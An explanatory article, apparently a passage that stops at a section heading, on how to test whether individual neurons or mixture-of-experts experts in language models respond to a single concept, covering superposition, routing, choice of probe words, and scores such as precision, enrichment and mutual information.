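# Testing whether a neuron or expert in a neural network is monosemantic

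## What it means for a neuron or an expert to be monosemantic

A component of a neural network is monosemantic when it responds to one concept and to nothing unrelated to it. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, apply the term mainly to neurons and experts in language models. Neurons are single numbers computed inside a layer, and experts are larger sub-networks that process only some of the text. A component with one known meaning is useful because researchers can monitor it, switch it off or look for its counterpart in another model. If a neuron labeled "chemical names" also responds to dates and surnames, all of these uses become unreliable, and nobody could detect the problem from the list of chemical names that led to the label.

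The usual test is to feed the model words from known categories and record how strongly the component responds to each word. The tester then checks whether one category stands out more than chance would explain, and whether there is a simpler explanation, such as the words in that category being unusually common. Before running the test, the tester has to define the claim, because "this expert is monosemantic" can mean several things.

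### Neurons, experts and routers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and passes this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Both parts add their results to the vector. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token by converting the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

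Neurons are in the feed-forward part. The layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights, with one row for each neuron, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives one number per neuron, high for some inputs and low for others. A second matrix turns these numbers into the vector that the layer adds to the hidden state. A neuron has input weights, which determine what it responds to, and output weights, which determine how its response changes the hidden state. Many recent models compute each neuron's value as the product of two such results, but their neurons still have input and output weights.

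In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller feed-forward networks (the experts) replace the single large one, and a router assigns each token to a few of them. The router is usually one more matrix, with one row for each expert. Expert i receives the score z_i = r_i · x, where x is the hidden state and r_i is the expert's row. The layer runs only the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs E_i(x), each multiplied by a weight p_i that depends on the scores:

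y = Σ p_i E_i(x), summed over the K selected experts

For example, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trained a small model of this type with a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. In each layer, the router sends each token to six of 64 experts, and each expert contains 512 neurons. Training such models normally includes a method for spreading tokens evenly across experts, because otherwise the router tends to send most tokens to only a few.

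### One concept or several

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) says that polysemantic neurons, the opposite of monosemantic ones, fire in response to multiple unrelated features of the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

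A claim of monosemanticity is always relative to a set of concepts, because that set determines which inputs count as unrelated. A neuron that responds to Paris, London and Rome has one meaning if the concept is European capitals and three if each city counts as its own concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to define a feature. They considered any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third definition, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Tests with labelled words more or less default to the second, because testers can only write word lists for concepts that have names.

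The leading explanation for mixed meanings is superposition, the storage of more features than the network has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues treat a feature as a direction: when the feature is present, the network adds a multiple of a certain vector to its activations. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network can use these extra directions, but the features then interfere, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same shortage as a trade-off, in which representing one feature leaves less room for others because the number of neurons is limited.

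Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon also shows why a component that reads a single direction may respond to several concepts. The component computes a dot product with that direction, so its response to any feature depends on the angle between the two. A neuron that reads exactly the direction of feature 1 has a response of 1 to that feature. The two neighbouring features lie 72 degrees away and produce a response of cos 72° = 0.31 each. The remaining two lie at 144 degrees and produce −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero, so the neuron responds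 to three features in total. Language models have the same problem. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) built experts that each read one direction and write one direction. They called these experts monosemantic by construction, but rated about 65% of them moderately polysemantic based on the words their outputs promote.

Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features at right angles to each other, but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons. The features do not interfere, but the first neuron responds to both with a strength of 0.71. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) distinguishes between mixed neurons and superposition. Functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely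 to line up with neurons, as Elhage and colleagues explain, but does not guarantee it.

### Putting a number on it

Jermyn and colleagues turned the definition into a score. They trained small two-layer networks on artificial data with 512 features, each present in about one input in 64. In their main task, a fixed random projection squeezed the 512 features into 64 numbers and the network had to recover the originals. Because the experimenters had invented the features, they could switch on each one alone, at a strength of 1, and record the response of every neuron. A neuron's score is then

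r = (largest response to any feature) / (sum of the positive responses to all features)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a neuron never responds. Suppose that a neuron responds to four features with strengths 5, 1, 1 and 1 and to no others. Its score is 5/8 = 0.625. A neuron that responds to one feature only scores 1, and one that responds equally to all 512 scores about 0.002. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic above 0.999, a threshold that they call arbitrary.

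A neuron with one strong second meaning can get the same score as one with several weak responses, though the first would mislead anyone who relied on the label and the second might be harmless. Responses of 5 and 3, for example, also give 0.625, and the pentagon neuron scores 1/1.62 = 0.62. The score also ignores negative responses. Jermyn and colleagues had to amend it for a task in which some neurons learned to detect negative inputs, and neurons in the gated layers of current language models can take large negative values too.

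Switching on features one at a time can also hide a neuron's false responses to combinations of features, and real text consists of combinations. In these experiments, the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, probably to filter out interference. A bias is a constant that the neuron adds before it applies ReLU. If the pentagon neuron has a bias of −0.4, its response to feature 1 falls to 0.6 and its response to either neighbour alone falls to zero, which gives a perfect score of r = 1. But if both neighbours are present without feature 1, the neuron still fires, with a response of 0.62 − 0.4 = 0.22.

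The deeper obstacle is that the denominator sums over all features, and no language model comes with a complete list of them, as toy data do. Suppose a tester examines the neuron with responses 5, 1, 1 and 1, using word lists that cover only the first feature. The tester will compute r = 1. If the neuron also responds with strength 9 to a concept missing from the lists, its true score is 9/17 = 0.53 and the label names the wrong concept. Omissions usually inflate the score, but they can also lower it. The four known responses give 5/8 = 0.625, and including a missing response of 100 would raise that to 0.93, with the label still wrong. A score from a partial list measures only how the component divides its response among the concepts on that list.

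A model's overall performance also doesn't show whether a particular neuron is monosemantic, so the neuron itself has to be examined. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks that had the same error on the task but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, just by changing the learning rate. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. Other networks that performed equally well relied on neurons that fired for a large share of the features.

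### Three claims about an expert

An expert produces a whole vector, so the score r does not apply to it directly. A claim about an expert's meaning may concern which tokens the router sends to it, what the neurons inside it respond to, or which next tokens its output makes more or less likely. Any one of these claims can be true when the others are false.

An expert that receives only one kind of token may still contain neurons that respond to many different things, because those neurons take in information that the router never uses. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) explain why in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*. The router computes one dot product for each expert, so any part of the hidden state orthogonal to all of the router's rows cannot affect the choice of expert at that layer. With 64 experts and a 1,024-dimensional hidden state, this part has at least 960 dimensions, and the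 selected expert processes it along with the rest. Across six models, they found that the language of the text, the token's identity and its position lay mostly in this part. An expert could therefore receive only tokens that share a grammatical role, yet contain neurons that respond to Spanish or to one particular word.

Conversely, a neuron can be monosemantic even when its expert's intake is not. The router may send the expert a mix of unrelated tokens, while one neuron inside it responds to month names and stays near zero for everything else.

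An expert's output may not match the tokens routed to it or the meanings of its neurons. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that the router can select an expert whose output is close to zero, so selection does not guarantee that the expert has much effect. An expert may also receive tokens from every subject and always promote a closing bracket, or receive one concept and promote another, such as receiving verb stems and promoting word endings. Even if each of its neurons has a single clear meaning, the expert sums the contributions of hundreds of them, and the sum may favour unrelated tokens.

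In trained models, the claims tend to go together to some extent, and Ahrac and colleagues explain why. When a token goes to an expert during training, the updates to that expert's row in the router and to the input weights of its neurons are all positive or negative multiples of the same vector, the token's hidden state. Over many tokens, the router's row and the neurons' weights therefore accumulate updates along the same hidden states. Ahrac and colleagues tested for the resulting link in three existing models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. Tokens with higher router scores produced stronger responses on the input side of the selected expert's neurons.

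This correlation concerns how strongly an expert responds and doesn't show whether it responds selectively. An expert may respond strongly to everything it receives, which may be a mixture. The coupling also depends on how developers balance the load across experts. One common method adds a penalty for uneven use of the experts to the training objective. In the models that Ahrac and colleagues trained, this penalty made the router's rows far more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.13 to 0.32 under a method that leaves the rows alone. Evidence about routing is therefore weak evidence about the inner neurons, and a tester who wants to make claims about both needs to measure both.

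### Specialised is weaker than monosemantic

An expert is specialised in a category when that category makes up a larger share of the expert's tokens than of the layer's tokens. Suppose that numerals make up 5% of the tokens passing through a layer and 30% of the tokens that one expert receives. The expert is specialised in numerals by a factor of six, but 70% of the tokens it receives are not numerals. An expert can therefore be specialised without being monosemantic, although a monosemantic component is always specialised in its concept. Published descriptions of "the number expert" or "the biology expert" often rest on specialisation alone.

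The stronger property is hard for an expert to attain when training spreads tokens evenly across experts. If six of 64 experts process each token, each expert has to process about 6/64, or 9.4%, of all tokens. Month names make up far less of ordinary text than that. An expert could reach that share with a very broad category, such as punctuation, or with a collection of narrower ones. Balancing is only approximate in practice, and the required share shrinks as models add experts without running more of them per token. Neurons have no required share, so a neuron can be inactive on almost all tokens.

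Routing two tokens to the same expert does not prove that they have anything in common. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out that the router is a linear map, so tokens with nearly identical hidden states must get nearly identical scores. Tokens with very different hidden states may also get similar scores, if the differences lie in directions that do not affect the scores. In pairs of tokens from five trained models, similar hidden states went with similar scores, while dissimilar hidden states went with either similar or dissimilar scores.

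Chaudhari and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of specialisation that requires some monosemanticity. They extended the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues to mixtures of experts, in which each expert compresses a vector of known features into a few dimensions and reconstructs it. An expert occupies a feature if the router sends it the inputs that contain only that feature. It is specialised if it occupies certain features and represents them relatively monosemantically, that is, with little interference from others. They measured interference by computing the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself, which is 1 for a feature free of interference and 2/5 for each feature in the pentagon.

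Mixtures of experts showed less superposition than an ordinary network with the same total number of parameters, and splitting the same capacity among more experts reduced superposition further. The ordinary network reconstructed its inputs more accurately at every level of sparsity, but its advantage shrank as the number of experts grew. In a larger experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with ten experts each on data with 100 features. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature monosemantically, 387 represented one and 152 represented two or more. When the researchers set up the router so that each expert began with its own features, the number that represented none monosemantically fell to 335.

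Experts were more likely to process inputs containing the features they represented, but the relationship was loose. When training started from ordinary random weights, experts with exactly one monosemantic feature processed 9.6% of all inputs, 17.9% of those in which their feature appeared with others, and 67% of those in which it appeared alone. These experts therefore did not process about four in five of the inputs in which their feature appeared with others, as concepts in real text always do.

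In this study, "monosemantic" describes how an expert represents a feature, and "more monosemantic" means only that there is less superposition. An expert that keeps two unrelated features perfectly separate would count as highly specialised in the study but polysemantic in the ordinary sense. Its individual neurons might still mix the two. The result also depended on some features being more important than others. When all were equally important, the experts put every feature in superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues leave open whether any of this applies to full-size language models, whose features nobody has listed.

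Research on such models has so far reached conflicting conclusions. Herbst and colleagues report that the neurons inside experts are close to monosemantic and that a one-sentence label fits most experts, though they don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) and Ye and colleagues report that a single expert covers many unrelated topics. These findings conflict partly because they rest on different measurements. Herbst and colleagues looked at inner neurons and at the texts where an expert's output is largest, while the other two groups looked at routing, so each group could be correct about the claim it tested.

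## Choosing the categories, the probe words and the score

After deciding whether the claim concerns an expert's routing, its inner neurons or its output, the tester has to choose the categories, the words to feed in and the number to compute from the responses. A poor choice of any of these can make an ordinary component look monosemantic.

### Where the categories come from

Testers take their categories from word lists written in advance, from a grammar parser, from the words a component responds to most, or from an algorithm that clusters words.

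The main advantage of a list written in advance is that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. But it covers only the concepts that occurred to its writer, and usually only typical examples of each. A list of time words will probably contain "hour" and "yesterday" but leave out "fortnight" and "overdue". A listed category may also stand in for some other property that its members share. For example, a neuron that responds to round things will look like a fruit neuron if the list contains fruit but no balls. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, a study of neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus, found that 121 neurons, or 13.8%, responded selectively to some of 50 object categories. It argues that a code for visual features explains these responses more fully than a code for categories.

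Long lists have a different problem, because almost any component will match something on them. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examined Network Dissection, a method that compares units in image networks (the equivalent of neurons) with more than a thousand labelled visual concepts. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the image area where it is active and the area that shows the concept overlap by more than 4% of the area the two cover together. Of three units with the highest scores for buses in their networks, at least one had practically no bus pictures among the 60 images that activated it most.

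A grammar parser labels each word in a text with its part of speech and its role in the sentence. It saves the tester from writing word lists, and it takes context into account, so "march" can be a verb in one sentence and a noun in another. However, its categories are grammatical, so the test may classify a component that responds to medical terms as a noun component. Parsers also rely partly on capital letters and word endings, so a component that detects capitals will match the label "proper noun" fairly well. Another problem is that the parser labels whole words, while the model processes tokens, which can be parts of words. If the model splits "chrysanthemum" into four tokens, the tester has to decide which of them count as a noun, and the router may send the first and last tokens to different experts.

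Many descriptions of experts get their labels from the top words: the tester lists the tokens with the highest scores and looks for something they share. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, described the experts of their model in this way. For every token in the vocabulary, they computed how often the router sends it to a particular expert:

vocabulary specialisation of expert E for token x = (occurrences of x routed to E) / (all occurrences of x)

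OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer and runs eight of them per token. For their table of examples, the researchers counted only the expert that the router ranked first in layer 7. They used a random 0.5% of the validation text from C4, a collection of web pages, and dropped tokens that occurred fewer than ten times. If the router spread each token's occurrences evenly, every expert would receive 1/64 of them, or 1.6%. For many tokens, one expert received a far larger share. Expert 7 received 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus" and 80% of those of "Quran". Expert 3 received 91% of "brother" and 78% of "daughter", and the researchers described it as specialising in family terms, though it also received 83% of "Daisy".

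Expert 37 is harder to label. It received every occurrence of "Sunday", "Tuesday" and "Thursday", but also every occurrence of "Christmas", "Olympic", "rugby" and "Championship". One reader might call it the calendar expert and another the sports expert, and the label "scheduled events" would cover nearly all of these words. "Tennis" may be an exception to the sports label. When the model was about to predict that word, the router ranked expert 48 first in 41% of cases. Muennighoff and colleagues describe expert 48 as focusing on connector words such as "Then".

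A label written to fit a list of top words will fit those words, so they can't also serve as evidence for it. Some words also rank high partly by luck, and their scores will tend to fall on new text. The tester therefore writes down the label, with a rule for what belongs under it, and then tries it on words that played no part in choosing it. New sentences with the old words are not enough, because "Sunday" will probably go to expert 37 again whatever the expert's speciality is. If the label "days of the week" is right, the expert should also respond to Monday, Wednesday and Friday, while an expert correctly labelled "sports" should respond to hockey and cricket. Ideally, somebody who has not seen the component's responses decides which new words the label covers.

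The label also depends on what the tester looks at. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activate units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. For one unit in the last convolutional layer, the volunteers answered "dogs". The photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". Only 4.3% of units in that layer had images in which at least 80% of volunteers saw a common object. For these units, the volunteers' label matched the class of the most activating photograph about a third of the time and never matched the class with the highest average activation.

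Clustering algorithms take a vector for each word and put nearby vectors into the same group. Nobody has to think of the categories, but somebody still has to set the number of clusters, which determines whether "Monday" and "June" belong together. More seriously, the test becomes circular if the vectors are hidden states from the layer under test. Words in a cluster then have similar hidden states by construction, so the router, being linear, gives them similar scores. Every tight cluster will seem to have an expert that specializes in it, even if the cluster corresponds to nothing a person could name. Vectors from a different model reduce the circularity, though models trained on similar text tend to arrange words in similar ways. Names chosen after seeing the clusters also need to be tested on fresh data, just as labels from top words do.

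Top words and clusters can therefore suggest a label, but they are poor evidence that the label is right. After using either one to find a candidate, a tester can write a new word list for that label before taking more measurements.

### What a closed list cannot show

A score covers only the concepts on the tester's list, so the tester also needs to consider how many others the component might respond to. Neuroscientists faced this problem with neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. Some of these neurons responded to different pictures of one celebrity but not to 100 pictures of other people or objects. This did not show that each neuron had a single meaning, because it might also have responded to people or objects that were not tested.

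Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many other things such neurons might respond to. They defined a neuron's sparseness, a, as the fraction of all the objects a person knows that make the neuron fire. Suppose that the neuron fires for s of the S pictures shown, and that every value of a was equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives the probability density of a:

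f(a) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · a^s · (1 − a)^(S − s)

Here C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. For a neuron that fires for one of 100 pictures, the density peaks at a = 1%, and there is a 95% probability that a is below 4.6%. For somebody who recognises 20,000 objects, 1% is 200 objects.

One neuron provides little information, so Waydo and colleagues extended the calculation to whole recording sessions, including the neurons that never responded. They had 1,425 units (signals attributed to single neurons) from 34 sessions with 11 patients, who saw an average of 88 pictures per session. They counted a response if a unit fired at least twice and its firing rate rose more than five standard deviations above baseline. The average estimate for a was 0.54%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. Yet in a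 session with 88 pictures, a neuron that responded at all would respond to only 1.3 on average. Most of these neurons would seem to have one meaning because the patients saw so few pictures.

The figure of 50 to 150 is uncertain. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the estimated sparseness, a, rises to 1.2%. The calculation also assumes that neurons respond independently and are equally sparse. Waydo and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound, because electrodes miss silent neurons and because the pictures showed people and places that the patients knew well. They add that the neurons might together represent only a few hundred recent or familiar items, in which case each would respond to one or a few. The estimate also doesn't show whether the objects that activate a neuron have anything in common.

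*A theory of the brain* describes one neuron that fired for pictures of the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not for other landmarks, and another that fired for a spider and a snake but not for other animals. If the set had contained only one picture from either pair, the experimenters would not have seen that the neuron also responded to the other.

The same arithmetic applies to words. If a tester draws n concepts at random and the component responds to none of them, it could still respond to up to about 3/n of all concepts, at 95% confidence. With 300 concepts, the limit is 1%, or 100 concepts in a language that has 10,000. This limit holds only for a random draw, and testers usually write their lists by hand. One strong response to an unrelated word refutes a claim of monosemanticity, but a lack of responses to other words on a closed list can't establish it, however long the list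 is. A tester can report only that the component responded to a single concept on the list, along with the list's length and how the tester compiled it.

### Which words to feed in

For each category, the number of different words matters more than the number of sentences. Suppose that a tester has ten time words and 1,000 sentences for each. This gives 10,000 measurements, but a component that responds to "Monday" in one sentence will probably respond to it in most of the other 999. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent measurements that clustered data of this kind are worth:

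n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of measurements, m is the number for each word type (each distinct word), and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same word type. If ρ is 0.5, the tester's 10,000 measurements are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. Spreading them over 200 word types, with 50 sentences each, raises this to about 390. With only ten word types, adding more sentences would not raise it above 20. The correlation can be even higher than 0.5. In OLMoE, every occurrence of "Sunday" in the sample had the same expert as its first choice. Because of this correlation, tests against chance should shuffle the category labels by word type, not by token.

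Running text makes this worse, because a few common words account for most of a category's occurrences. Of 200 time words that reach an expert, 150 may be "year". The tester can compute the score for each word type and then average the scores, so that "year" counts once. Some categories have few members. There are seven days of the week, and adding abbreviations or translations helps only a little, so there will always be less evidence for a claim about weekdays than for one about animals.

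Words from outside the category are just as important, because a set of only time words can't show whether the neuron or expert also responds to other words. The set should include a random sample of the text the model normally processes, including punctuation, numerals, program code and fragments of words. A test that used only English nouns would have missed expert 27, the most specialised OLMoE expert in layer 7 at about 90%, which received many non-alphabetic tokens and letters from scripts such as Cyrillic and Devanagari.

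A random sample will contain few near misses, so the tester has to add them deliberately. For each simpler explanation of the expert's responses, the set needs words that fit the explanation but don't belong to the category. An expert that seems to respond to time words might respond to measurements of any kind, which "mile" and "kilogram" would reveal. If it responds to certain spellings, it should also respond to "may" as a verb and "second" in "second place". It might also respond to anything about appointments and schedules, so the set should include "meeting" and "calendar". Some of the words outside the category should be as common as the words in it, because frequency is the most important rival explanation.

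### Scoring a yes-or-no response

An expert either receives a token or doesn't, so a tester can put the results into a table with four cells. Suppose a layer processes 50,000 tokens, including 1,000 time words, and one expert receives 1,000 of those tokens, including 200 time words.

| | Time words | Other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to this expert | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not sent to this expert | 800 | 48,200 | 49,000 |
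| Whole layer | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

Precision is the share of the expert's tokens that belong to the category, 200/1,000 = 20%. Recall is the share of the category's tokens that reach the expert, also 200/1,000 = 20%. The two are equal here only because the expert receives as many tokens as there are time words.

Enrichment is precision divided by the base rate, which is the category's share of all tokens in the layer. Time words have a base rate of 1,000/50,000 = 2%, so the enrichment is 20%/2% = 10. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding a time word inside and outside the expert. There are 200 time words and 800 other tokens inside, and 800 time words and 48,200 other tokens outside, so the odds ratio is (200/800) / (800/48,200), or about 15.

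Time words make up only 20% of this expert's tokens, even though by most standards it is a strong specialist in them. A reader given only the enrichment of 10 or the odds ratio of 15 would not know this. A claim that the expert is monosemantic requires high precision but not high recall, because a model may divide time words among several experts that each handle nothing else. Low recall does suggest that the label is too broad, for example if the expert receives only weekdays.

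Mutual information measures how much one fact reduces uncertainty about another. Let e stand for whether the token reaches the expert and c for whether it is a time word:

I = Σ p(e, c) · log₂ [ p(e, c) / (p(e) · p(c)) ]

The sum runs over the four cells of the table. In each, p(e, c) is the cell's share of all tokens, and p(e) and p(c) are the shares of its row and column. For the time-word expert, I is about 0.009 bits. The uncertainty about whether a token is a time word is 0.141 bits, so learning whether the token went to this expert removes about 6% of it. Mutual information also works with many categories and experts at once. However, it is positive for any kind of dependence, so an expert that receives unusually few time words can score as high as one that receives unusually many.

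Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the difference between two distributions, P and Q, by comparing each with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ P · log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For routing, P can be the distribution of time words over the experts and Q the distribution of other tokens. If each token goes to several experts, the tester must first rescale the frequencies to add up to 1. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, used the divergence to compare how Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 128 experts per layer, routes different languages. They found that languages shared experts most in the middle layers and least in the early and late ones.

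This kind of score describes a whole layer and doesn't identify the expert responsible. To apply it to one expert, the tester can reduce each distribution to the share of tokens that reach the expert and the share that don't. In the example, these shares are 20% and 80% for time words, and 1.6% and 98.4% for other tokens, which gives a divergence of 0.073.

Some of these scores depend on the mix of words. Testers often use balanced lists, with as many words inside the category as outside it. Suppose a tester feeds in 500 time words and 500 other words, and the expert receives both kinds at the same rates as in running text. It will receive 100 of the time words and about eight of the others, so its precision will be 92%.

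| Score | Running text, 2% time words | Balanced list, 50% time words |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 20% | 92% |
| Recall | 20% | 20% |
| Enrichment | 10 | 1.8 |
| Odds ratio | 15 | 15 |
| Mutual information | 0.009 bits | 0.073 bits |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.073 | 0.073 |

The expert is the same in both columns. A precision of 92% is correct for the balanced list but badly misleading as a description of the expert in normal use. Testers who use balanced lists should therefore recalculate precision at the base rate of ordinary text, using the recall and the share of words outside the category that reach the expert. Enrichment can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate. Its maximum is 50 for a category that makes up 2% of tokens and 2 for one that makes up half, so rankings by enrichment favour rare categories.

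OLMoE's vocabulary specialisation is a form of recall, computed separately for each token in the vocabulary. It measures how often "Sunday" goes to a given expert, but not what else that expert receives. In a sample of a million tokens, an expert with an equal share would be the first choice for about 15,600 of them. If "Sunday" occurred 100 times and always went to that expert, the expert's specialisation for "Sunday" would be 100%, yet "Sunday" would make up only 0.6% of its tokens. To find out whether the expert is monosemantic, a tester would need to know what the other 99.4% are.

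Muennighoff and colleagues also computed a version of the score in which x is the next token, either the true one or the model's prediction. In later layers, experts specialised more in the predicted token than in the input token. A tester who sorts results only by input token could therefore miss an expert's real category.

### Scoring a graded response

A neuron produces a number, so the tester has to either set a threshold and fill in a four-cell table or compare average responses. Gale and colleagues found that these approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same unit. They recorded how 5,210 units in AlexNet responded to 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly, then scored each unit in several ways.

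For precision, they took the 60 photographs that activated a unit most and computed the share that came from the commonest class. An earlier study had counted units above 75% as object detectors. Another of the scores, class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), compares averages:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_notA) / (μ_A + μ_notA)

Here μ_A is the unit's mean activation for photographs of class A, and μ_notA is its mean activation for all the others.

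One unit in the first fully connected layer did very well on both. Monarch butterflies appeared in 59 of its top 60 photographs, a precision of 98%. Its CCMAS was 0.92, which means that monarch photographs activated it 24 times as strongly, on average, as other photographs. But the dataset contained 1,241 monarch photographs, so the 59 in the top 60 gave a recall of 5%. The unit's activation was zero for 72 of the monarch photographs.

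A lower threshold would catch more monarchs but also more photographs of other things. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used informedness, which is recall plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is the share of photographs from other classes that fall below the threshold. At its best threshold, the unit had an informedness of 0.82, yet more than 99% of the photographs above that threshold did not show monarchs, because monarchs were rare. For example, a recall of 94% and a specificity of 88% would give an informedness of 0.82, but the photographs above the threshold would include fewer than 1,200 monarchs and about 86,000 photographs of other things, which is 12% of the 720,000 in the other classes.

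The CCMAS is misleading for a related reason. More than 100,000 photographs from other classes activated the unit, but almost 600,000 photographs produced no activation, which kept the average for other classes close to zero. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 90%. Gale and colleagues also computed the share of a class's photographs that activated a unit more strongly than every photograph from any other class. The highest share for any unit was 8%.

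They conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors, though they accept that this depends on the definition. One fairly lenient definition they consider requires a threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms, so that precision and recall are both above 50%. For the time-word expert, neither is above 50%.

A unit that fails as a monarch detector may still be monosemantic. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to some unknown feature that occurs more often in monarchs than in other classes. If that feature were an orange and black pattern, the unit would have a single meaning that is missing from the list of classes. Low precision for one category therefore shows that the label is wrong, but a better one may exist.

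Precision among the top responses is also a poor guide to the weaker ones, which can together make up much of what a component does. In *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a neuron with a very selective response to a picture of Stonehenge fired 45% of its spikes for that picture and the rest during 11 other pictures or between trials. A tester should report precision at several thresholds, including low ones.

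### Where to put the cut-off

Studies often use a cut-off to turn scores into a number of specialised experts. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, did this for Hebrew and English. They ran 1,300 parallel passages through several models, one language at a time, and computed an index with the same form as the CCMAS:

index = (a_Hebrew − a_English) / (a_Hebrew + a_English)

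Here a_Hebrew is the mean probability that the router assigns to the expert on Hebrew tokens, and a_English is the same for English tokens. An expert counted as Hebrew-specialised if its index was above 0.1, English-specialised if it was below −0.1, and shared otherwise. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, 28 experts were Hebrew-specialised, 44 were English-specialised and 56 were shared, so by this measure 56.2% of the 128 experts were specialised for one of the languages.

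An index of 0.1 indicates a weak preference. The expert's mean probability is 1.22 times as high for Hebrew as for English. If the model processed equal amounts of both, 55% of the expert's total routing weight would go to Hebrew and 45% to English. Some experts had a much stronger preference, but they count the same as the weak ones in the figure of 56.2%.

Bar Joseph and colleagues also averaged the index over all 48 layers for each expert number, so each of the 128 "experts" in this count is an average of 48 experts. The model has 128 experts in each layer, or 6,144 in total, and those with the same number in different layers are separate networks. If the index leans strongly towards Hebrew for expert 5 in one layer and strongly towards English for expert 5 in the next, the two values cancel out, and number 5 counts as shared. The proportion of individual experts above the cut-off could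 be quite different from 56.2%.

A cut-off also needs a chance baseline, which is the number of experts that would pass it if language made no difference. The baseline depends on how many tokens each expert processes. If the tester counts tokens and each token is independent, an expert that receives about 100 tokens from each language will exceed 0.1 in either direction about 16% of the time by chance. An expert that receives 10,000 from each will almost never do so. Bar Joseph and colleagues had at least 100,000 tokens per language, so chance probably doesn't explain most of their count, but tokens from the same passage are not independent and some experts receive very few.

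The obvious baseline is to split the English passages at random into two halves, treat the halves as two languages and count the experts that pass. Bar Joseph and colleagues list such a split among their checks, along with alternative cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.20, but they give the 56.2% without the count from the split for comparison. They also acknowledge that the models tokenize Hebrew and English words differently, which may affect routing. A split within English would not detect that effect.

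Comparing models at the same cut-off is more informative than the percentage for one model. In the base version of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, 34 of 128 expert numbers passed the cut-off, but only one did after further training on a mixture of Hebrew and English. A fall of that size is hard to attribute to the choice of 0.1 as the cut-off, although both counts still rely on averages over layers.

Chen and colleagues used a much higher threshold for experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took the 15 experts that each language used most in a layer, and called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of the expert's routing frequency summed over ten languages. If an expert served all ten equally, each would account for 10%. Even so, an "exclusive" expert could receive almost 60% of its use from the other nine languages. When the researchers later needed a set of shared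 experts to steer the model, they counted every expert as shared unless one language exceeded 70%. An expert with 50% of its use from one language could therefore count as exclusive in the first analysis and shared in the second.

The result depends on the list of languages as well as the cut-off. The ten languages tested included Spanish but not Portuguese, so an expert that handles both could count as exclusive to Spanish with a share of 45%. If it handled Portuguese as often as Spanish, adding Portuguese to the list would reduce the Spanish share to 31%, and the expert would no longer count as exclusive to any language.

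## Testing whether a category assignment is statistically reliable

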